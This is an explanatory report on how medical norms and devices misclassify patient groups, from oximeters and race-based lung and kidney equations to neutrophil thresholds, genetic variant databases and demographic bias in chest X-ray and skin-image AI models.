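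Wrist heart-rate sensors also detect the pulse with light, usually green, which melanin absorbs more strongly than red. A weaker signal does not necessarily make the heart rate wrong, because the sensor only has to count the dips in light, not measure their size as it would for oxygen saturation. It fails only when it can no longer distinguish the beats from noise. Noise comes mostly from movement, so exercise is a harder test than rest. The sensors are checked against an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Cameras can also estimate a pulse from video of the skin. The OptoBeat paper cites an analysis of more than 400 videos of 73 people, in which the signal was weaker relative to the noise on darker skin.

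A blood pressure cuff that is too small for the arm has to be pumped up further to squeeze the artery shut, so the reading is too high. A person with large arms may then get a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and drugs for it, without having the condition. This error makes healthy people look ill, the reverse of the oximeter's error. Checking for it requires measuring the same arm with a cuff of the correct size.

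Wrist-worn step counters detect steps from the rhythm of a swinging arm. Someone pushing a walking frame keeps both hands on it, and someone who shuffles makes only small movements, so the counter can miss steps that an observer would see. Step counts are also used as a proxy for physical activity, but a person who has pushed a wheelchair for an hour may have a count near zero. Better calibration can help people who use walking frames, but wheelchair users need a device that measures pushes or effort.

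These mechanisms predict the direction of a reading's error but not its size, which determines whether a doctor should worry. EXAKT's approach would work for each of these sensors, provided researchers recruit enough people whose bodies the designers did not consider.

### From a wrong reading to harm

EXAKT measured the errors directly, but it could not show whether they harmed patients, because staff rightly ignored the test readings and used a separate oximeter to guide treatment.

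Oximeter readings that are too high could harm patients. Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, generally pays for oxygen at home only when saturation is below about 88%, and Putcha and colleagues note that it accepts an oximeter reading as proof. A patient with a true saturation of 87% and a reading of 90% would not qualify. Symptoms don't always reveal the error, since some people with COVID-19 had dangerously low oxygen without feeling breathless. Even when patients do feel breathless, the reading may reassure their doctor. Tobin and Jubran warn that readings that are too low can also cause harm by leading doctors to put patients on ventilators unnecessarily.

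There is less evidence that oximeter errors harm patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that occult hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that there were too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about its effects. Patients with occult hypoxaemia fairly consistently did worse than others, and among those with it, there were signs that Black patients received poorer treatment than white patients. Severity of illness could explain part of this, because very sick people have worse circulation, which makes oximeters less accurate, and are also less likely to recover. To measure the harm, researchers would have to change the readings that doctors see, for example by giving some hospitals a more accurate oximeter, and then compare treatment and survival.

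## What changes when a medical norm is recalculated

Whether a test result is normal depends on the people chosen for comparison, so no measurement can settle it the way an arterial blood sample can show that an oximeter was wrong. If researchers choose other people, or combine the same people's data differently, a patient can be reclassified from healthy to ill without any change in her body. Several medical specialties have recently replaced a norm, and researchers have counted the patients who were reclassified.

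### How laboratories decide what is normal

Until the 1960s, each laboratory worked out its own "normal range" from a loosely defined group of patients (Timbrell, 2024, *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*). In 1969, Gräsbeck and Saris proposed using carefully selected healthy people instead, which led to today's reference interval. Guidelines now recommend sampling at least 120 people. In a sample of 120, the interval covers the middle 95%, or 114 people, with three above it and three below. Each limit therefore depends on a handful of people, and a group that makes up 5% of the sample contributes six people.

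Recruiting 120 healthy people is slow and expensive, so many laboratories adopt a reference interval from a manufacturer or a published study. Others use software such as *refineR*, which estimates the interval from patients' test results. These laboratories get far more data, but it comes from people whom doctors decided to test instead of from volunteers.

No single reference interval works for lung function, because tall people and young adults can blow out more air. Researchers therefore measure healthy non-smokers and fit an equation that predicts a result from age, sex and height. Doctors usually count a patient's result as normal if it is at least 80% of the prediction. Another common method sets a lower limit that 5% of healthy people fall below.

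### Two opposite errors

A norm can fail to reflect a real difference between groups. Timbrell gives the example of vitamin B12, which tends to be higher in Black people than in others, although laboratories have mostly based their reference intervals on white people. A Black patient's level can fall far below what is usual for her and still be inside the interval, so doctors have probably missed deficiencies.

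Giving a group its own norm is a mistake when its results differ because something has harmed it. Suppose healthy adults of a certain age and height can blow out an average of 4.0 litres in one second in group A and 3.5 litres in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 litres in both. The lower limit of normal is then about 3.2 litres for A and 2.7 for B. If B's average is lower because its members grew up breathing polluted air, someone from B who manages 3.0 litres may have lost half a litre to pollution, and this result counts as normal under B's norm. But if B's average is lower because its members have shorter torsos, B's norm is right, and using A's limit would wrongly flag 26% of healthy people in B.

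The reference data look the same in both cases, no matter how many people from B volunteer. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to find out why the averages differ, or whether people in B at 3.0 litres become ill more often than people in B at 3.5 litres.

### Lung function with and without race

The dispute over lung function is about which of these errors doctors have been making. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* traces the spirometer, which measures breathing, to nineteenth-century attempts to prove that Black people were inferior. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative published separate equations for white people, Black people and two groups of Asian people. Black people have, on average, 12–15% lower lung function than white people of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance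 in spirometry reference equations*. In 2022, the initiative published a race-neutral equation, in effect a weighted average of the groups in the same data. The American Thoracic Society, the main American body for lung specialists, recommended it in 2023.

A hypothetical Black veteran has a lung condition that dates from his military service. The race-specific equation predicts that he can blow out 3.4 litres in one second, and the race-neutral equation predicts 3.7. He blows out 2.5, which is 74% of the first prediction and 68% of the second. If his other results don't affect the decision, switching to the race-neutral equation raises his disability rating from 10% to 30%, an increase worth about $4,100 a year. It also bars him from firefighting, because the standard for that job requires at least 70%.

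Researchers applied both sets of equations to a national health survey and scaled the results up to the American population:

| Change after switching to the race-neutral equation | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Lung impairment without blocked airways | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
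| Yearly disability payments to veterans | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

Most people in the firefighting row will never apply for the job, so the effect on careers is much smaller. Children were also reclassified. In *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, 111 of 281 Black children went from being labeled normal to having reduced lung function, which the study defined as below 90% of the predicted value.

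Despite these new labels, the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well. Their C statistics, the chance that a random person who has the outcome has a worse lung result than a random person who doesn't, differed by about one percentage point at most. The C statistic measures how well a test ranks people, and lowering every Black patient's score by a similar amount hardly changes their order, though it moves many of them across a cutoff, as the shift in oximeter readings did. At the usual cutoff, the race-neutral equation found more of the Black participants who had or later developed lung problems, but also gave more false alarms. Among white and Hispanic participants, it found fewer such people and gave fewer false alarms.

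A lower lung function score can be bad for a patient who needs surgery. Removing part of a lung can cure lung cancer, but surgeons hesitate if too little lung function would remain. In a randomised experiment, 225 American surgeons read about a hypothetical patient whose predicted lung function after the operation was 49% with the equation for Black patients and 42% with the race-neutral one. With the higher figure, 79% recommended removing a lobe of the lung, compared with 53% with the lower figure. If the lower figure is the better guide to risk, using it will spare some patients dangerous operations, but otherwise it will deny them a chance of a cure.

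### Both sides of the dispute over race

People who want race out of the equations argue that it is a poor stand-in for what affects the lungs. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, on the American veterans' health service, finds childhood pollution, nutrition and unequal health care more plausible explanations than innate differences. The categories are also crude. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, a study of a hospital that serves many poor patients, "Black" covered immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean as well as Americans whose families had lived there for generations. For some patients, a technician had guessed the category.

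Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that the history is racist but opposes parts of the change. He points out that people whose ancestors lived nearer the equator tend to have longer limbs relative to their torsos, which affects lung function. He also argues that averaging several groups widens the normal range, which already spanned as much as two litres at some ages, so doctors will miss more disease, especially in white patients. And if clinics stop recording race, researchers may be unable to study disparities.

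His worry about missed disease in white patients has some support, since the race-neutral equation detected fewer of those who were ill. The argument from body proportions is weaker, because a clinic could measure the torso directly. He also cites longer telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, in people of African ancestry. But he says short telomeres raise the risk of scarring lung disease, so this doesn't explain why a healthy Black person would have a lower result.

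Wallbanks's best point may be that the race-neutral equation added no new people to the data. It uses the same data as the 2012 equations, which left out large samples from Oman, Iran and Pakistan because they varied too much. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, agree that their field has done a poor job of including diverse people. They cite nine publications in which race-neutral methods matched symptoms, lung damage or deaths more closely than race-specific ones. These results favour race-neutral methods more than the national comparison did, which was nearly a tie. Cooper and Stanojevic also think every existing equation relies on an outdated idea of health.

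Wallbanks would ideally test everyone between the ages of 20 and 30 and compare each person's later results with their own baseline. This would avoid racial categories and detect later losses well, but damage from a polluted childhood would already be part of the baseline. It also can't help a 60-year-old who was not tested at 25.

Doctors seem to mostly prefer race-neutral equations. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, an American survey with only 66 respondents, 64% preferred them and 9% preferred race-specific ones. Respondents rated a possible new equation that included additional factors about as highly as the existing race-neutral one. Rules outside the clinic change more slowly. Most American states use the American Medical Association's guides to decide compensation for injured workers. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End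 Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* reports that the next update of the guides will remove race, and that the researchers who proposed this also want a remedy for workers whose impairment doctors had underestimated.

### Kidney function and the transplant queue

Kidney medicine has gone further, because it tried to make up for the old norm's effects on patients. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A higher level gives a lower estimate. Because some studies had found higher creatinine in people who identified as Black, the equations raised the estimate for Black patients (HCPLive, 2026). The widely used 2009 equation multiplied it by 1.159.

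Americans can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the multiplier for Black patients got 20.9 with it, so she couldn't start until her kidneys got worse. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner without the multiplier. The common estimates also matched direct measurements of kidney function poorly, so the problem was one of accuracy as well as fairness.

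The 2021 equation has no race term. It gives slightly lower estimates of kidney function for Black patients and slightly higher ones for everyone else, so some non-Black patients now look healthier than before. The change divided kidney specialists for years. Nephrologist Vanessa Grubbs, quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), recalls opponents saying that it would not resolve disparities. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the equation unevenly.

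A new formula does not by itself restore the years of waiting time that some patients lost under the old one. Since 5 January 2023, hospitals have had to check their waiting lists and backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old equation had disadvantaged, according to *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a page from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants.

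Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues examined the policy's results in the records of 181,314 kidney transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received waiting-time credit, HealthDay reports. The median credit was 1.7 years and the average about 2.4, from a total of 51,061 years. The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Boston Medical Center. They could not randomise hospitals, so other changes in those years may account for some of the increase. Kidneys are scarce, and moving one candidate forward can move another back. The justification is that the old equation had put the candidates who received credit too far back.

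The correction still missed many people, especially those with the fewest medical records. At the transplant centre in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible, but only 109 received credit, and 104 did not have the laboratory records that the rule requires. Patients without credit were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis. Someone who first saw a doctor after her kidneys had failed has no older result to prove that she would have qualified earlier.

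### Neutrophils and the Duffy-null blood type

The older norm for neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection, did not account for a real difference between populations. Doctors usually diagnose a shortage, called neutropenia, when the count is below 1,500 cells per microlitre of blood. Many people of African or Middle Eastern ancestry have the Duffy-null blood type, in which a gene variant keeps a certain protein off their red blood cells. The variant protects them against one form of malaria and lowers their neutrophil count, but it does not make infections more likely.

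*Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* put the lower limit for healthy Duffy-null people at 1,010 neutrophils per microliter. In Jazan, a Saudi province, the local lower limit is 2,500. *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* reports that this limit classed 50.9% of the Saudi blood donors in one study as below normal. The same review describes 115 children whom doctors had investigated for a low neutrophil count with no other blood abnormality. The Duffy-null variant explained the low count in 49 of them, including 29 with counts below 500, which doctors normally consider severe. Over a median of two and a half years, infections were no more frequent in the 49.

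Researchers checked whether the people with low values became ill, which is better evidence than a count of how many were relabelled. Their findings also make the consequences of the old norm look avoidable. According to *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients*, the usual thresholds for cancer trials would exclude 20–30% of Duffy-null people. Among African American patients who had a bone marrow biopsy for an isolated low neutrophil count, 63% had the variant. Psychiatrists stop clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, when neutrophils fall, and some patients have lost it for no medical reason.

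A separate norm for Black patients would not be a good solution, because a lower limit for everyone recorded as Black would hide real neutrophil shortages in the many who don't have the Duffy-null blood type. Estimates of how many have it range from 25–50% of Americans of African ancestry, in *Incidence of Typical Neutrophil Count With Fy(a-b-) Status Among Hematology Referrals* (Parekh, Lerner and colleagues, 2025), to about two thirds of Black Americans, in *A Case of Duffy‐Null‐Associated Neutropenia in a Patient With Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*. Parekh and colleagues also found that the blood type explained 50 of 78 referrals to a Boston clinic, and about nine of those 50 patients were neither Black nor born in Africa or the Caribbean. A blood test identifies people with the Duffy-null type without using race.

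### Genetic variants wrongly called harmful

Genetic laboratories also depend on comparison groups. When a patient with thickened heart muscle has an unusual variant, the laboratory checks how common it is in the general population. A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare disease. The check fails if the comparison group leaves out the people who carry the variant.

Suppose 1 in 50 people of African ancestry has a harmless variant that is almost absent elsewhere. If the comparison group contains ten people of African ancestry, there is an 82% chance that none carries it (0.98¹⁰), in which case the variant looks rare and suspicious. With 200, the chance is under 2%.

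Arjun Manrai and colleagues showed in 2016 that laboratories had reported heart-muscle variants in Black Americans as harmful and later reclassified them as benign. *Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusiveness in Genetic Analysis Will Empower the Future* (Brunt and Northrup, 2023) gives the number of these variants as five. Such false alarms also affect relatives. According to *Genetic testing including targeted gene panel in a diverse clinical population*, doctors screened family members, advised carriers to limit their activity, and in some cases considered implanting a defibrillator.

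The databases have improved since then. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* tested two of them on rare metabolic disorders included in newborn screening. The researchers searched genomes in a public research collection for variants that the databases listed as causing these disorders. Because the disorders are so rare, nearly every match had to be a mistake. Both made fewer mistakes over the six years studied, but HGMD still implied about a hundred times as many affected people as ClinVar. With HGMD, people of African ancestry were more likely to get a false result, but this bias was no longer significant after the researchers removed common variants, as newer guidelines recommend.

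Cancer databases have a related problem, because they can misclassify inherited variants as cancer-associated. *Identification of germline population variants misclassified as cancer-associated somatic variants* found that 6,957 of the 1.9 million variants in one such database also occurred in the general population. About 76% of these occurred in people of African ancestry, compared with 59–64% in most other groups. People of African ancestry have more genetic variation in general, so part of this gap would exist even if the database had treated every group alike.

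Correcting labels one by one does not improve polygenic scores, which estimate a person's risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many variants. Most people in the studies that supply those effects have had European ancestry. Many of the variants in a score do not cause the disease but tend to be inherited with one that does, and these patterns of inheritance differ between ancestries. A score can therefore rank risk accurately among people of European ancestry but poorly among others, and only studies that include more people of other ancestries can correct this.

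### Age and body mass

Age norms can lead to both false alarms and missed disease. *Reference Interval Estimation from Mixed Distributions using Truncation Points* notes that laboratories mostly sample young, healthy adults, while most patients are older, take medicines and have other illnesses. Ruth, at 58, may get a false alarm from an interval based on 30-year-olds. But an interval based on people in their eighties would make disease look normal, because many of them have illnesses that haven't been diagnosed.

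Thresholds for body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, are based on the risk of disease instead of the middle 95% of the population. In a country where most adults are overweight, the middle 95% would class most of them as normal. The usual thresholds are 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity, but British guidelines use 23 and 27.5 for people of South Asian, Chinese, Black African and some other backgrounds, who tend to develop diabetes at a lower weight. This group-specific norm makes doctors act earlier, whereas the one for Black patients' lungs made them act later. It will still be wrong for some people in each group.

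### Why a new label is not yet a benefit

Two hospitals that adopt the same equation can report different numbers of changed labels, because the count depends partly on which norm each hospital used before. The count also cannot show which label was right, so researchers have to follow the patients whose labels changed to find out.

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital examined lung tests from 24,662 patients. According to epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025), switching from the old equation to a race-neutral one moved 19.2% of the Black patients from normal to abnormal. Their lungs declined at a rate similar to that of patients whom both equations classed as abnormal. This supports the new label only if patients whom both equations classed as normal declined more slowly. Even then, it would show that the label identifies illness,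 not that it helps patients. A patient benefits if the label leads to effective treatment, but she may be worse off if it leads only to more tests, a higher insurance premium or the loss of a job.

The kidney study came closest to measuring a benefit because it counted transplants, but it did not measure how long people lived. The surgeons' experiment measured recommendations for a hypothetical patient. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. Because they are switching at different times, researchers could compare diagnoses, treatment and survival at hospitals that changed early and late, before the last ones switch.

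## Diagnostic image models tested by patient group

Researchers can publish a new norm for lung function as a formula that anyone can check, but a model that reads X-rays contains millions of values set by a computer during training, and nobody can tell from them how the model will treat a given group. Researchers have to run the model on images for which they already have answers and count the errors for each group. They have done this most often with chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large collections of them.

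### The 2021 findings

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on three American collections and found that sensitivity differed between subgroups in all three. The gaps were smallest when they trained on the combined collections.

Much of the same team then studied whether such software could safely decide whose X-ray can wait, a use hospitals have in mind for it. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. For each subgroup, they counted how often a model gave ill patients the label "no finding", which means that the patient's record lists none of the diseases in question. An ill patient given this label may go to the back of the queue.

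In the collection from a Boston hospital, ill patients were more likely to be labelled "no finding" if they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had a higher rate of this error. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), men and people over 80 had the highest rates. But the figure for people over 80 came from 37 images, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

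The team argued that these mistakes were not random. A model that was just less accurate on some patients' images would miss more illness and also raise more false alarms, but in nearly all their tests, the groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms. They concluded that the models were selectively labeling these patients healthy, and perhaps amplifying a habit doctors already had.

### A model compared with three radiologists

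Those models learned from disease labels, whereas CheXzero, a vision-language model, learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports. To test it for pneumonia, researchers measure whether an image matches "The patient has pneumonia" better than "The patient has no pneumonia". In theory, a model that never sees labels should inherit less of their bias. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, using the three American collections plus one from Spain and one from Vietnam.

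The researchers could compare the model with three radiologists on 666 of the images, which came from Stanford. Overall, the model did as well as the radiologists or better. Its AUC (another name for the C statistic used to compare the lung equations) was between 0.917 and 0.938 on three findings. However, the model's false negative rate differed more between subgroups of sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, especially between Black women and white men.

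The 666 images are a weak basis for that last comparison. About 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection show Black patients and about 41% show women. If the test images have the same mix, only about 15 show Black women, and fewer still show a Black woman with a particular disease. One more missed case could change that group's rate by more than ten points. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for one of these comparisons, which so few patients cannot justify. The figure probably reflects the 1,000 random resamples the researchers drew from the same images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using only three radiologists is another limit. The study also did not test radiologists working with the model.

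The larger collections give more reliable estimates. In the Boston collection, the model called ill women aged 18–40 healthy about 20 percentage points more often than ill women over 80. Many people would expect the reverse, since the oldest patients are often frail and have several diseases at once. Younger adults, women and Black patients were most often wrongly called healthy, while the groups with fewer missed cases had more false alarms.

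On the Spanish images, Yang and colleagues checked 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. False negative rates for men and women differed by more than 5 points for 31 of them, and by as much as 24 points for multiple nodules. Between adults under 40 and people over 80, the gap was above 20 points for 45 of the 48. It was 100 points for a tracheostomy tube, a breathing tube through the neck. The model detected every tube in one age group and none in the other, most likely because one of the groups had only a handful of such images.

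### Whether the model or the test is at fault

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the 2021 experiment could not support its conclusions. Their first objection was that it used one threshold for everyone, although disease rates differ between groups. In the Stanford collection, 9% of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40.

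An invented model shows what this does. It estimates the chance that a woman is healthy from a sign in the image and from the share of women her age who are healthy, having inferred her age from the picture. The sign is equally informative at every age. It averages 0 in ill women and 2 in healthy women, with a standard deviation of 1. The model calls a woman healthy if the chance is above 50%. If p is the share of healthy women in her age group, the sign then has to exceed

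1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

This is 2.16 for the older women and 1.66 for the younger ones.

| | Women over 40 | Women under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are healthy | 9% | 21% |
| Ill women wrongly called healthy | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Healthy women wrongly called ill | 56% | 37% |
| Share of "healthy" results that are wrong | 26% | 22% |

No model could make fewer errors overall with this information, yet the model in this example misses ill younger women three times as often. The group with more missed illness also has fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern too, including in the last row, and saw it as evidence of selective underdiagnosis. Since the example produces the same pattern, the pattern does not show that a model has learned doctors' prejudices.

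Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that unequal rates of missed illness put a group at a disadvantage even if disease rates explain them. If the model used the older women's threshold for the younger women, the younger women's rate of missed illness would fall to 1.6%, but 56% of the healthy ones would get false alarms. The team was wary of setting a separate threshold for each group because the number of thresholds multiplies as traits combine, thresholds based on small groups are unreliable, and people describe their own race inconsistently.

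The second objection concerns the labels, which software had produced by searching radiologists' reports. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the software had marked "no finding" and found the label right for only 64.1% of them. The labels' accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for people over 80 and best for those aged 18–40.

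If the test images contain the same errors, those errors can hide a model's misses, as the hospital's records did for the invented blood test. They can also make a better model look worse, because a model that detects illness the doctors overlooked will seem to raise false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the 2021 team split each collection at random, so the training and test images shared whatever bias there was.

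Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a further objection, about traits that go together, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) explain the problem with an example in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. If a model does badly on old people, and more of the women than the men are old, it will look biased against women. The effects of age and sex are hard to separate because few images remain once researchers have divided patients by sex, age and race.

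According to The Pathologist, the 2021 authors conceded much of this in their reply, including the points about disease rates and the labelling software. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that must be addressed before hospitals use the models.

The 2025 study addresses some of the objections. Radiologists had labelled about 45,000 of its test images, so errors by labelling software can't explain the gaps in those images. But the study again used one threshold for all groups. The radiologists had smaller gaps on the same patients, which shows that disease rates don't make large gaps inevitable for a reader. This result also fits the invented example, because a reader who can't tell a patient's age from the image can't lower the threshold for younger women.

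Zhang and colleagues offer the best clue to why models miss more illness in some patient groups. At a fixed threshold, their standard model missed more illness in Black patients than in white patients, but its AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. This suggests that the model separated sick from healthy patients about as well in both groups and that much of the gap came from where the threshold was set. For older patients, the AUC was much lower. Either their images are harder to read or their labels are worse, and a new threshold cannot fix either problem.

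### Age, sex and race in the image

Yang and colleagues also tested how much information CheXzero's internal representations of images contain about patients' sex, age and race. They trained a simple classifier on the representations of 480 Boston images, balanced across subgroups. It identified women with an AUC of 0.92, people aged 18–40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78, although CheXzero had not been trained to recognise these groups. Three experienced radiologists judged sex fairly well, age much less well and race barely better than chance.

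Models' ability to identify race from medical images is hard to remove. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes earlier work by Banerjee and colleagues, whose models could still identify race in images so degraded that experts would not have recognised them as medical images. The relevant features were also spread across the whole image, so cropping out one region would not help.

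A model takes a demographic shortcut when it relies on signs of age, sex or race instead of signs of disease. Being able to read a trait does not prove that a model uses it this way, and Yang and colleagues say only that it might explain the gaps. A 2024 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went further, and its senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Medical Xpress (2024) that it was the first to link models' ability to read these traits to unequal performance across groups.

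Using such a trait is not always a mistake, since the invented model made the fewest possible errors by inferring each woman's age. But it relied on 21% of younger women being healthy, which is true only of the hospital where it was trained. It would raise far too many false alarms at a screening clinic, where most young women are well, and would miss more sick young women at a hospital that young people visit only when very ill.

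### Photographs of skin

Models trained on skin photographs can also learn shortcuts unrelated to the patient's body. Clinicians sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious spot, and The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that learned to associate these marks with cancer and gave 40% more false positives when they were present. In another dataset, some images came from a cancer clinic, where staff often put a ruler beside a tumour, and the rest came from a general clinic that used a different camera. A model could learn to associate rulers and certain cameras with cancer, which would not help a patient taking the picture on a phone. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have built a tool, G-AUDIT, that looks for such patterns before training. In one image collection, it ranked image height and width and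 the year of collection as the greatest risks.

For patients with dark skin, the main problem is a severe shortage of images. In 2020, Google scientists published a model that recognised 26 skin conditions about as well as dermatologists did, and a year later it became the basis of a phone app, DermAssist, in Europe. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, report that only 46 of the model's 16,530 training images showed the darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, an average of fewer than two per condition. Only one of the 4,146 validation images showed this skin type, so the validation could not measure accuracy on the darkest skin.

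Google said it had gathered more data before releasing the app. Vandersluis and Savulescu found no prospective trial and no public figures on how the app performed in use, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it helped or harmed people with dark skin. Its developers may have set it to favor false alarms over missed cancers, in which case dark-skinned users would mostly get needless worry and appointments.

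Daneshjou and others, cited by Petersen and colleagues, found that models for diagnosing skin disease performed differently on different skin colours. They greatly reduced the difference by training the models further on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. These images provided both more data and better labels, so it is unclear how much each contributed. King's Health Partners (2026) describes SkincAIr, a project in which King's College London and African partners are building an app to help health workers in sub-Saharan Africa recognise neglected tropical skin diseases. A project like this can collect the missing images where the patients live.

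### Retraining the models

The simplest remedy is to show the model a small group's images more often during training. Zhang and colleagues compared nine training methods on chest X-rays and found that none, including several designed to help whichever group had the worst results, beat this rebalancing.

Rebalancing can make a model more accurate for one group but less accurate for another. Carruthers, Straw and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Representational ethical model calibration* with a model that predicts blood sugar control from UK Biobank records, not images. Its average error was 0.169 on a normalised scale. When they trained it more heavily on the patients for whom it performed poorly, the error for those patients fell by about 0.03, but it rose by about 0.08 for the other patients and by 0.04 overall.

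Other methods aim at equality directly. A fairness penalty adds the difference between groups to the error that the computer minimises during training:

training loss = error + λ × gap

When Zhang and colleagues raised λ, the weight on the penalty, far enough, the differences in sensitivity and specificity disappeared, but only because the model got worse for everyone. Petersen and colleagues call this levelling down. They argue that this is expected when the task is harder in one group, since no change to the training method can supply information that the images lack. In one study they cite, models trained only on women were still worse at detecting some lung conditions in women than in men, possibly because breast tissue obscures part of the lungs in an X-ray. For such a condition, a penalty can equalise detection rates only by making the model miss the condition in more men.

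More recent experiments have had mixed results. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model that detects glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina (*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*). AuntMinnieEurope reports a test on pneumonia that combined balanced sampling with an adversary, a second model trained to predict the patient's sex while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) summarises a study by Yupeng Zhang and others, who trained models to give diagnoses with similar certainty in every subgroup.

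| Experiment | Gap between groups | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty, chest X-rays (Zhang and colleagues) | Closed | Worse in every group |
| Adjusted model, glaucoma (Gu and colleagues) | Accuracy gap 69% smaller | 53.15% accuracy |
| Balancing and adversary, pneumonia (AuntMinnieEurope) | Sensitivity gap between the sexes wider | AUC steady at 0.864 |
| Similar certainty, skin lesions (Yesil Science) | Sensitivity gap from 0.50 to 0.26 | AUC from 0.94 to 0.97 |
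| Similar certainty, glaucoma (Yesil Science) | Sensitivity gap from 0.41 to 0.31 | AUC from 0.71 to 0.72 |

The 69% reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that is nearly guessing has little room to be better for one group than another. If about half the images showed glaucoma, guessing would be right half the time. In the pneumonia test, retraining improved sensitivity for both sexes, but more for men. The original model was better at telling men with pneumonia from men without it (an AUC of 0.882, against 0.837 for women) and raised more false alarms in women. Whether the retrained version is fairer therefore depends on whether missed cases or false alarms matter more.

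The skin-lesion result is the best evidence that a gap can narrow without a loss elsewhere, and doctors can use the method without giving it a patient's race or sex. But a gap of 0.26 is still large. The model could, for example, catch 90% of cases in one group and 64% in another. Methods that work for one trait may also fail for several at once. *FairEnc (2026)*, another glaucoma study, criticises earlier approaches for needing a separate model for each trait and tries to reduce bias across several traits in one model.

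Developers could also create artificial images of a missing group. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes RoentGen, which generates realistic chest X-rays from written descriptions. Carruthers and colleagues suggest generating extra training examples for the patients a model serves badly. This may help if a group is rare but its disease looks the same as in other people. It is unlikely to help with melanoma on dark skin, because the generator would have almost no such images to learn from.

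Improvements in fairness often don't carry over to new patients. The MIT researchers could make their X-ray models fairer, but this worked best on patients like those in the training data, for example from the same hospital. BioDiritto's *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) summarises the paper as finding that fairness is unpredictable when a hospital's patients differ from the original ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on images from Boston, where it was developed, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a fairness test done elsewhere, and few manufacturers publish any fairness tests.

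These results do not cover the newest systems. Matsuo and colleagues describe models that draft whole radiology reports and answer questions about an image, and still list bias and poor performance at new institutions among the unsolved problems.

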